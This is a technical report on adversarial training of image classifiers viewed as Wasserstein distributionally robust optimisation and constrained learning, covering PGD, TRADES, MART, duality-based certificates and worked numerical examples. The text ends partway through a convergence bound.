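# Adversarial training as distributionally robust optimisation and constrained learning: accuracy tradeoffs and certified guarantees

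## Background: adversarial training, transport distances and duality

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to keep its output correct under small, deliberate changes to its inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each example within a fixed limit to make the model's error as large as it can, and the model learns from the altered example. The method developed in image recognition, and most of its theory concerns classifiers, which assign each input x, such as the pixels of an image, one label y from a fixed list.

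A classifier with parameters θ usually outputs a probability for every label. The zero-one loss is 0 if the most probable label is correct and 1 if it is not, so its average is the error rate. Its gradient with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Training therefore uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. This loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. We write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss and P₀ for the distribution that produces the data. Ordinary training aims to minimise the clean risk, which is the expected loss under P₀.

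An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the phenomenon to the way small changes add up in a linear score. If a score w·x has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. The paper's logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, and 99% once each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could move by 0.25.

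For that linear model the worst perturbation has an exact formula. With labels y = ±1 and intercept b, the largest loss the adversary can reach is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversary simply takes ε‖w‖₁ off the margin. (The paper prints the ε term with an extra factor of y, which is right only for y = 1.) Deep networks have no such formula. For them Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as linear near x and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

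### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one objective:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P₀.

The expectation is the robust risk against a pointwise adversary that can move every input by at most ε. For images, the norm usually measures the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximisation attacks the network, and the outer minimisation trains it to withstand the attack.

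Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual approximate method for the inner problem. It starts at a random point within ε of x and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓℓ(θ; xₜ, y) ),

where α is the step size and Π returns any point that has strayed too far to the nearest one within ε of x. (The name is odd for a method that climbs; it descends on the negative of the loss.) On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. Training then updates θ with the gradient of the loss at the final point.

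Danskin's theorem justifies that update if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the true inner maximum. Neither condition holds, because networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) have kinks and PGD finds only approximate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues instead tested PGD experimentally, starting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks, but, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out isolated, higher maxima that gradients fail to reach.

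In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) argued that because the inner problem is generally non-concave, it is unclear whether training converges, and the attack may miss the worst perturbation. They also proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

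A second criticism of adversarial training was that it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on these images after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. The min-max objective has no separate term for the clean risk, so the only remedy within this formulation is a smaller ε.

These two complaints prompted the reformulations. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the adversary alter the data distribution as a whole, which makes it possible to compute some worst cases and bound others. Constrained learning minimises one expected loss while keeping others below set limits, so clean risk can have its own limit.

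### Attacked, true and certified accuracy

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks when the allowed perturbations form a norm ball. Papers therefore report one of two substitutes, which readers often mistake for the true value.

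Suppose a classifier mislabels 30 of 100 test images under an attack, including any it mislabels without the attack. Its accuracy under that attack is 70%. This is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, because a better attack might fool it on more images. Now suppose a verifier proves that 55 of the images are labelled correctly under every allowed perturbation. This certified accuracy of 55% is a lower bound. The robust accuracy is therefore between 55% and 70%, and the 15 images that were neither mislabelled under the attack nor certified are unresolved.

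Accuracy against a particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower it. The 2017 MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Weak attacks can overstate robustness by much more than this. With large ε, networks trained on fast-gradient-sign examples learned to handle that attack but had no robustness against PGD.

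RobustBench reduces the problem by running AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the images that survived the earlier ones. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, at ε = 8/255, had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% once its developers' own evaluation, with one more attack, was included. The agreement is reassuring, but both numbers are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left certified accuracy out of the benchmark because certificates often fall well below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification. That choice is sensible for ranking models, but guaranteeing accuracy requires a lower bound on it, or equivalently an upper bound on error. A certificate is a proved upper bound on loss or error against every adversary of the stated kind, including those nobody has tried.

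### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

DRO chooses θ to minimise the largest expected loss over an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions against which the model must perform well. The sets most relevant to adversarial training contain every distribution within a certain distance of P₀, or in practice of the training sample. Some distances, such as the χ²-divergence, are infinite when a distribution puts weight where P₀ has none, so an adversary under such a limit can only reweight existing images. An altered image is a new point, so including it requires a distance that measures how far probability has moved.

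Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two distributions as piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other: it records how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Take a distribution P with half its mass at 0 and half at 2 on a line, and a distribution Q with half at 1 and half at 5. Every coupling has this form, for some t between 0 and ½:

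| | to 1 | to 5 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | t | ½ − t | ½ |
| from 2 | ½ − t | t | ½ |
| total | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The row totals are P and the column totals are Q. Multiplying each entry by its distance and summing gives an average move of 3 − 2t. This is smallest at t = ½, when the mass at 0 goes to 1, the mass at 2 goes to 5, and the average move is 2.

A coupling can also split the mass at a single point. If P puts all its mass at one point and Q divides it equally between two, a coupling can send half to each, but no map that gives each point a single destination can turn P into Q. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) credits Kantorovich with introducing this relaxation in 1942. For finitely many points, finding an optimal coupling is a linear program.

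The Wasserstein distance of order p, for a distance d between points, is

Wₚ(P, Q) = least value, over couplings of P and Q, of ( E[ d(Z, Z′)ᵖ ] )^(1/p),

where Z and Z′ are the origin and destination of a unit of mass. For p = ∞ the quantity to minimise is the largest distance that any mass moves, ignoring sets of probability zero. In the example the two halves move by 1 and 3, so W₁ = 2, W₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24 and W∞ = 3. The distance never falls as p rises, and Kuhn and colleagues give the proof that W∞ is its limit.

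The order of the Wasserstein distance determines how much an adversary can concentrate an attack. If one of 100 equally weighted points, all far apart, moves by 3, then W₁ is 0.03 and W₂ is 0.3, but W∞ is 3 because it doesn't depend on how much mass moves.

In classification, an adversary who could relabel a cat as a dog would raise the loss without changing the image. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with a label-preserving cost, which equals the usual cost between inputs if the labels agree and infinity if they differ. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, use the same cost and point out that it fixes the share of each class. In the earlier example of four points on the line, suppose 0 is a cat and 2 a dog in P, while 1 is a dog and 5 a cat in Q. Every plan except t = 0 now has infinite cost. That plan makes moves of 5 and 1, so W₁ rises from 2 to 3.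 If both points of Q were cats, no plan would have a finite cost.

### Multipliers as prices

Lagrangian duality replaces a constraint with a penalty in the objective, weighted by a multiplier. It applies both to the Wasserstein ball, which limits how far the adversary can shift the data distribution, and to a cap on clean risk, which limits the learner's choice of model.

Take the problem of maximising √u subject to u ≤ 4. The answer is 2, at u = 4. Now remove the limit, charge γ for every unit above 4, and refund γ for every unit left unspent. The problem becomes maximising √u + γ(4 − u) over all u ≥ 0. The best choice is u = 1/(4γ²), and the value is

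D(γ) = 1/(4γ) + 4γ.

This is 4.25 at γ = 1, 2.9 at γ = 0.1 and exactly 2 at γ = 0.25. It can never be less than 2, because any u within the limit incurs no penalty and still gives at least √u, which can be as large as 2. Weak duality is the general fact that every non-negative γ gives an upper bound on the constrained maximum. Strong duality is the further claim that the lowest of these bounds equals the maximum, as it does here.

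Stanford CME 307's *Lecture notes duality* introduces the multiplier γ as the price worth paying for a little more of a scarce resource. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 increases the maximum from 2 to 2.24, and this gain of 0.24 is close to the optimal price of 0.25.

The adversary solves a maximisation problem, so the dual bounds the worst-case loss from above, which makes duality useful for certificates. In the minimisation problems that textbooks usually start from, the dual gives a lower bound instead. The multiplier γ ≥ 0 need not be optimal for the upper bound to hold, but the maximum of the penalised loss must be computed or bounded from above. A PGD attack does neither, because it may stop below that maximum.

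Strong duality can fail. eCampusOntario's *Strong Duality* gives the standard sufficient condition, due to Slater, that the problem is convex and some point satisfies the constraints strictly. For a maximisation, convexity requires a concave payoff. Suppose instead that an adversary can choose only u = 0 or u = 1, which makes the problem non-convex, and that each choice has payoff u and uses u of a budget of ½. The constrained maximum is 0, but the dual bound with multiplier γ ≥ 0 is the larger of γ/2 and 1 − γ/2, which is never below ½. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, explain such gaps by plotting each choice's payoff against the amount of budget it uses. The dual bound is the height at which a supporting line crosses the budget. In this example, the line through the two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), has height ½ at a budget of ½.

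The adversary can attain the dual value if it is allowed to randomise. Perturbing with probability ½ keeps the average cost within the budget and gives an average gain of ½, which closes the duality gap. A coupling that splits mass has the same effect, so duality for Wasserstein balls can be exact even when the loss is not concave.

### Notation

The symbols below keep one meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
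|---|---|
| ε | Radius of the Wasserstein ball, or the largest perturbation allowed to each input |
| δ | Perturbation of a single input |
| γ | Transport price: what the adversary pays per unit of transport cost |
| φγ | Robust surrogate: the largest value, over altered inputs, of the loss minus γ times the cost of the alteration |
| τ | Clean-loss limit: the highest clean risk permitted |
| ν | Dual variable: the weight that training adjusts to enforce τ |

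Notation varies across the literature, especially for the letter ρ. Mądry and colleagues write ρ(θ) for the robust risk, Sinha and colleagues write ρ for the radius, and Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses ρ for a parameter that controls the tradeoff between clean and robust performance. Kuhn and colleagues use γ for a coupling and r for the radius, whereas Sinha and colleagues use γ for the transport penalty, as this report does. Kim and Kwon use δ with a data point as its subscript for a distribution concentrated on that point.

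The budget ρ in Sinha and colleagues' paper differs from a W₂ radius ε in value as well as notation, because they define distance as the least average transport cost, without taking a root, and usually use a squared norm as the cost. A budget of ρ = 0.04 in their paper is therefore a W₂ radius of ε = 0.2.

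## Pointwise and distributional adversaries

The min-max objective gives the adversary a separate limit of ε for every input. A Wasserstein ball sets one limit for the data distribution as a whole. If the order of the Wasserstein distance is ∞, the two limits have the same effect:

max over Q with W∞(P₀, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] = E_P₀[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Both sides use the same norm, and the transport cost is the label-preserving one, so only inputs can change. Staib and Jegelka proved the equality in 2017 in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. If the pointwise adversary sends every input to its worst perturbation, no input moves by more than ε, so the distribution of the altered inputs lies within W∞ distance ε of P₀. The left side is therefore at least as large as the right. Now take any Q in the ball. Some coupling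 turns P₀ into Q without moving any mass by more than ε, so the loss at each destination is at most the largest loss within ε of its origin. Averaging over the origins gives the opposite inequality.

For finite p, only the average p-th power of the distances moved has to be at most εᵖ, and a pointwise adversary always meets this condition. More generally, Wₚ never decreases as p increases, so for a fixed ε the ball of order ∞ lies inside the ball of order 2, which lies inside the ball of order 1. The distributional adversary is therefore at least as strong as the pointwise one, and the worst-case loss never gets smaller as p decreases.

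A distributional adversary can be much stronger than a pointwise one with the same ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so any two images are at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 8/255, an adversary of order p = 1 can therefore replace 3.1% of the images with any others and leave the rest unchanged, provided the labels stay the same. For p = 2 the share is (8/255)², or about 0.1%. Results for different p at the same ε therefore describe threats of quite different severity.

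A model's loss against the pointwise adversary is never higher than its loss against the distributional one, but training against the stronger, distributional adversary doesn't necessarily give the best model against the pointwise one. When Staib and Jegelka attacked MNIST classifiers with an iterated fast gradient sign method, a network trained on that same pointwise attack had the lowest error, ahead of their networks trained with order p = 2. They suggested that their algorithm might not have found the optimum, or that training against the stronger adversary might have reduced pointwise performance. As they raised p from 2 to 7, the results approached those of pointwise training, and the distances that individual images moved clustered around ε, as the theory predicts.

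### Robust error as a knapsack problem

With the zero-one loss, the distributional adversary's best strategy has a simple form. Let rᵢ be the distance from training point i to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, given the label of point i. If the classifier already gets the point wrong, rᵢ = 0. Moving mass any less than rᵢ gains nothing, and moving it further wastes budget. So the adversary only has to decide how much mass vᵢ to move from each point to its nearest error. For n equally weighted points the problem is

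maximise Σ vᵢ subject to Σ vᵢ rᵢᵖ ≤ εᵖ and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1/n.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) derived it for a general transport cost in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. Taking the p-th power of distance as the cost and εᵖ as the budget gives the version for order p. Every unit of mass adds the same error, so the adversary starts with the points nearest the decision boundary and works outwards until the budget runs out.

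Suppose a classifier correctly labels four equally weighted points that lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the boundary. Let ε = 0.25. The budget εᵖ is 0.0625 for p = 2 and 0.25 for p = 1.

| Distance to boundary | Mass moved, p = ∞ | Cost of moving the whole point, p = 2 | Mass moved, p = 2 | Cost of moving the whole point, p = 1 | Mass moved, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.0025 | 25% | 0.025 | 25% |
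| 0.2 | 25% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 20% | 0.125 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | | 30% | | 20% |

The pointwise adversary reaches the two nearest points without needing its full allowance on either. The distributional adversary can use what is left to move other points. For p = 2, moving the two nearest points uses 0.0125 of its budget and leaves 0.05. Moving the third point takes 0.0625, so the adversary can move 80% of that point's mass. For p = 1, moving the three nearest points uses 0.2, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to move a fifth of the last point's mass.

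These fractions depend on letting the adversary split a point. If it had to move whole points, robust accuracy for p = 2 would be 50%, the same as for the pointwise adversary. The effect is large here only because there are four points. The greedy solution splits at most one point, so on a test set of 10,000 images splitting changes the error by less than 0.01 percentage points. Staib and Jegelka give a similar bound for losses that are Lipschitz in the input, meaning their rate of change has a fixed limit.

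The calculation can also start from an error level ρ. For order 1, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that worst-case error is at most ρ exactly when ρ times the average distance to the boundary, taken over the fraction ρ of the data nearest to it, is at least ε. In the example, the nearest 80% of the mass lies 0.3125 from the boundary on average, and 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25. In finance, this average over the worst cases is called conditional value-at-risk. A classifier that minimises worst-case error also maximises this average when ρ is set to the error it achieves.

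The adversaries also differ at very small budgets. With p = 1 and ε = 0.01, the distributional adversary can move only part of the nearest point's probability mass across the boundary, and the error is 0.01/0.1 = 10%. Doubling the distance to that point would halve the error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, for a finite dataset and a small enough ε, the best classifier makes the fewest errors on unaltered data and, subject to that, has the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. In the pointwise problem at ε = 0.01, every classifier that gets all the points right with a margin above 0.01 has zero robust error, so a larger margin brings no further improvement.

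For a neural network, the distances rᵢ are hard to compute, so researchers have to search for nearby errors. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, ran such a search and then solved the allocation problem over the inputs they found. One CIFAR-10 network classified 84.6% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, their strongest attacks lowered its accuracy to 55.5% for p = ∞, 25.2% for p = 2 and 12.9% for p = 1. These figures, like any accuracy under attack, are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

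### TRADES and MART

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave clean risk its own term in the objective. They started by splitting the robust error of a two-class classifier:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. In the four-point example with p = ∞, clean error is 0% and boundary error is 50%.

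Reducing either clean error or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues take x uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and alternate the label between consecutive intervals of length ε. A classifier that matches every label has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so altering the points doesn't change its predictions, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%.

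Their training method, TRADES, replaces both errors with differentiable losses. Write p(x) for the vector of label probabilities that the network outputs, and p_y(x) for the probability of the correct label. In its usual form, TRADES minimises

E[ −log p_y(x) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ],

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the two predictions agree, and about 0.23 if the perturbation lowers the favoured label of a two-class prediction from 90% to 60%. The cross-entropy term stands in for clean error and the divergence for boundary error. The divergence doesn't involve the label: it penalises a prediction for changing, whether or not the prediction was right.

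Raising β shifts the balance towards robustness. In the 2019 CIFAR-10 tests, with ε = 0.031, raising β from 0.1 to 5 cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on robust error, but only for two classes and with a transformation of the clean loss that TRADES omits for simplicity. They call the multi-class version heuristic. A low TRADES loss is therefore not a certificate of robustness, even if PGD finds the maximum.

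MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, gives more weight to examples that the network finds difficult. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, started from an experiment on a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 13% of its training images. When they stopped perturbing those images during training, robustness fell sharply. When they instead stopped perturbing an equal number of correctly classified images, it barely changed. Their loss for one example is

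BCE( p(x̂), y ) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̂) ),

where x̂ is the altered input that PGD finds by maximising cross-entropy. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds to −log p_y(x̂) the penalty −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability given to any wrong label. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is 0.05 for an image whose correct label has probability 0.95, and 0.9 for one whose correct label has probability 0.1, so MART puts most of its pressure for stability on the difficult images.

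### A common form for PGD training, TRADES and MART

TRADES does not fit the ordinary DRO problem because it compares the prediction at each perturbed input with the prediction at the original input. The ordinary DRO objective is an expected loss under the perturbed distribution Q, and Q alone does not determine which original input each perturbed input came from.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solved this by giving each example two copies of its input. The starting distribution consists of triples (x, x, y). The adversary can move the first copy at the usual cost, but any change to the second copy or to the label costs infinity. A loss g(x′, x, y) can then use the moved input x′, the original x and the label together:

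| Method | Loss g(x′, x, y) in the framework |
|---|---|
| PGD training | CE(x, y) + β · CE(x′, y) |
| TRADES | CE(x, y) + β · KL between the predictions at x′ and x |
| MART | BCE(x, y) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL between the predictions at x′ and x |

Here CE(x, y) is the cross-entropy of the prediction at x. Bui and colleagues recover the standard pointwise methods by making the cost of moving an input infinite beyond a distance of ε. They prove the equivalence through the dual problem, but it also follows directly. A transport plan with finite cost now moves no input by more than ε, so its average cost is automatically within the budget. The shared budget therefore never restricts the adversary, which can move each input to the worst point within ε of it.

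The match with the original methods is inexact. PGD training as Mądry and colleagues defined it has no clean term, though the same argument works if g contains only the loss at x′. MART is harder to fit because Wang and colleagues' attack maximises cross-entropy while training minimises a different loss, and a min-max problem has to use one loss for both. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they modify the attack, and their version also computes the boosted cross-entropy on the clean input, so they recover only a close relative of MART.

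The framework produces new methods when the transport cost beyond ε is steep but finite, so that an input can leave the ball but is penalised for it. On CIFAR-10, these versions raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.5% to 44.8% for PGD training, from 49.1% to 49.9% for TRADES and from 48.2% to 49.1% for MART. These gains are modest, and they don't measure resistance to a distributional adversary, because AutoAttack is a pointwise attack. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, noted that papers often justified their training methods by a distributional threat and then tested them against pointwise attacks. Their paper also rewrote the framework more simply, as a maximum over couplings of the expected value of a loss that depends on both the original and the perturbed input. For order ∞ this gives TRADES, and a finite p gives a distributional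 version.

### An attacker or a change in conditions

The pointwise adversary models someone trying to alter an image without being noticed. Each image has to pass inspection on its own, which is a reason to limit each perturbation separately. Leaving one image untouched does not help hide a large change to another. On this view, a finite order unrealistically lets the attacker use budget left over from one image on another. The attacker also needs a lot of information. Bai and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution, and the knapsack solution requires comparing the distances of all the inputs before allocating the budget.

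A shared budget makes more sense for an attacker who alters many inputs and is limited by the total distortion, for example because a monitor checks only the average change across a large batch. Such an attacker should follow the strategy Bai and colleagues describe, making small changes to images near the decision boundary and larger changes to those further away. Splitting mass also has a natural meaning here, since the attacker can alter inputs of a given kind only some of the time. But the distortion measure has to match the one the monitor uses, and the average squared pixel change is chosen more for convenience than because monitors have been observed to use it.

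Q can also represent the conditions in which the model will be used, with no attacker involved. Bai and colleagues connect this reading to Knightian uncertainty, the economist's term for not knowing how well a model or dataset describes the world. Finite orders have a clear advantage here. Suppose one image in a thousand is of a type missing from the training sample and lies at distance 1 from everything in it. These images alone make W∞ between the sample and the true distribution at least 1, but they may add as little as 0.001 to W₁.

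Staib and Jegelka use the triangle inequality to extend this to unseen data. If P₀ lies within ε₁ of the training sample, a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the sample contains every distribution within ε₂ of P₀. A model with a low worst-case loss over this larger ball therefore has a low loss on new data that a pointwise adversary has perturbed by up to ε₂. How useful this is in practice depends on how small ε₁ can be.

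However, many real changes in conditions fall outside these balls. If a new camera brightens every pixel by 20/255, the distance between the old and new distributions is 20/255 for every order p, ignoring pixels already near white. A ball of radius 8/255 therefore excludes this change, though most people would consider it trivial. The label-preserving cost also fixes the share of each class, so if a hospital begins to see more patients with a rare disease, its new distribution is outside the ball at any radius. Sets that reweight the data can cover that case. Also, the change inside the ball that does the most harm to a particular network is unlikely to be the one that occurs.

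For finite p, a change in conditions is generally the more convincing interpretation of the adversary, while the pointwise limit better describes someone tampering with individual images. A user may well care about both. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) anticipate this in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* with an objective that adds order-2 and order-∞ penalties to the clean loss. They left training on it to future work because of the computation required, and instead took networks that were already pointwise robust and fine-tuned them against the order-2 adversary.

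### Moving brightness within one image

The phrase "Wasserstein adversarial attack" also has an unrelated meaning. In a 2019 attack by Wong and colleagues, the distribution is a single image. Dividing each pixel's brightness by the total turns the image into mass spread over a grid, and the attacker moves some of that mass to other positions. Moving a dot that holds 1% of the brightness one pixel to the right produces an image at a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 from the original, although it may change two pixel values drastically. Doubling the brightness of every pixel leaves the distance at zero, because the division cancels the change.

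Levine and Feizi (2019) gave the first certificate against this attack in *Wasserstein Smoothing*. They describe a change to an image as flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels, add random noise to those flows, and average the classifier's answers over the noise. No rearrangement of brightness within Wasserstein distance ρ can change the prediction if the leading class's average score is at least exp(2√2·ρ/σ) times that of any other class, where σ is the scale of the noise. They estimate the averages from 10,000 noisy samples per image, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

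In this work, the Wasserstein distance replaces the norm ‖δ‖ as the measure of distance between images. The adversary is still pointwise, with a separate limit for each image.

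## Pricing the adversary: duality and penalised training

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so no algorithm can find the worst one by checking them all. Duality turns the problem into a search for one number, the transport price γ, and a separate search around each data point. For a finite order p and a radius ε > 0,

max over Q with Wₚ(P₀, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γεᵖ + E_P₀[ φγ(θ; x, y) ] },

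where

φγ(θ; x, y) = max over x′ of { ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ d(x′, x)ᵖ }.

Where no maximum exists, "max" means the least upper bound. The adversary's budget is εᵖ. The robust surrogate φγ is the largest value the adversary can achieve on one example for the loss minus γ times the transport cost. It is never below the ordinary loss, since leaving the input unchanged has zero transport cost. The term γεᵖ adds back the penalty for using the whole budget. The right-hand side averages over P₀ alone, so a sample from P₀ is enough to estimate it.

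Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved the equality for a broad class of transport costs. Within days, Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, published a very similar result for costs that are powers of a distance. Both results require the loss to take the higher value wherever it jumps, but they don't require it to be concave, so they apply to neural networks.

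### A worked example

Take the loss z²/2 on a line, a single data point at z₀ = 1, and the cost (z − z₀)². The clean loss is ½. At a price of γ = 2 the adversary maximises

z²/2 − 2(z − 1)².

The derivative, z − 4(z − 1), is zero at z = 4/3. The loss there is 8/9 and the transport cost is 1/9, which incurs a penalty of 2/9, so φγ = 8/9 − 2/9 = 2/3. If the budget is 1/9, which is a W₂ radius of 1/3, the dual bound is 2/9 + 2/3 = 8/9. This equals the loss at 4/3, which the adversary can reach within the budget, so no distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss.

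Other prices also give valid bounds for this ball, but looser ones:

| γ | Altered point | Distance moved | φγ | Bound for radius 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 8/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 1.02 |

At a price of ½ or less, the surrogate is infinite, because the loss grows at least as fast as the charge.

The formula also reproduces the knapsack result for four points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the decision boundary. For the zero-one loss, Blanchet and Murthy show that φγ is 1 − γrᵖ for a point at distance r, or zero if that is negative. With p = 2, ε = 0.25 and γ = 4, the four surrogates are 0.96, 0.84, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.45. Adding γε² = 0.25 gives a worst-case error of 70%, which matches the robust accuracy of 30% found earlier. Moving either of the two nearest points to the boundary raises the loss by more than the penalty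 γr². For the third point, which the adversary splits, the increase in loss equals the penalty.

Blanchet and Murthy prove the general rule behind this behaviour. If the optimal dual variable is positive, a worst-case distribution uses the whole budget and moves mass only to points that maximise the penalised loss. Gao and Kleywegt show that with N training points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most N + 1 points, so the adversary never needs to split the mass of more than one training point.

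### Why the two sides are equal

One direction takes a single line. Choose any Q in the ball and a coupling that moves P₀ to Q within the budget. For every γ ≥ 0,

E_Q[ℓ] = E[ ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ d(x′, x)ᵖ ] + γ E[ d(x′, x)ᵖ ] ≤ E_P₀[φγ] + γεᵖ.

The surrogate is the largest value the first bracket can take at each point, and the budget limits the second term.

For the other direction, *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) treats the worst-case loss as a function V(b) of the budget b. A larger budget can only help the adversary, so V never decreases as b grows. V is also concave, because if one distribution is within budget b₁ and another is within budget b₂, an equal mixture of the two is within the average budget and achieves the average of their losses. The same randomising argument closed the duality gap in the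 earlier example with two choices.

A concave curve has a supporting line at each interior point, which touches the curve there and never goes below it. Let γ be the slope of the line at b = εᵖ. Its height at budget zero is the largest value of V(b′) − γb′ over all budgets b′, which is the most the adversary can achieve when transport is penalised at rate γ instead of limited. Without a shared limit, the adversary can choose the best destination for each data point separately, so this maximum is E_P₀[φγ]. Since the line touches V at b = εᵖ, V(εᵖ) = γεᵖ + E_P₀[φγ].

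Replacing one joint choice with separate choices requires a measurability condition, which any finite training sample satisfies. This version of the theorem also allows infinite transport costs, so it covers the label-preserving cost.

### Training at a fixed price

To train a robust model for a chosen radius, one would minimise the dual expression over θ and γ together. Sinha and colleagues drop the chosen radius, fix γ, and minimise the average surrogate over the training examples. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

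1. Draw an example (x, y) and set x′ = x.
2. Run gradient ascent on ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² to find an altered input x̂.
3. Hold x̂ fixed and update θ ← θ − α∇_θ ℓ(θ; x̂, y), where α is the step size.

The training loop closely resembles PGD training but has no projection step. An input keeps moving as long as the gain in loss exceeds the added penalty, so inputs where the loss rises steeply move further.

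Step 2 is easy when the penalty weight γ is large enough. Suppose the loss has smoothness constant L in its input, meaning that its input gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then the second derivative of the loss along any line is at most L. The penalty γ‖x′ − x‖² has second derivative 2γ, so the penalised loss has second derivative at most L − 2γ. If γ > L/2, this bound is negative and the penalised loss is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > L because they allow any transport cost with second derivative at least 1, such as half the squared distance.

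Strong concavity also justifies step 3, because gradient ascent can now find the true inner maximum that Danskin's theorem requires.

### Convergence, and why ReLU networks fall outside the theorem

Let F(θ) be the expected surrogate. The convergence theorem assumes that the gradients of the loss change at bounded rates in both the input and the parameters, and that γ > L. With a suitable constant step size, T updates satisfy

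(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ σ√(8L_F Δ/T) + 2M²η/(γ − L).

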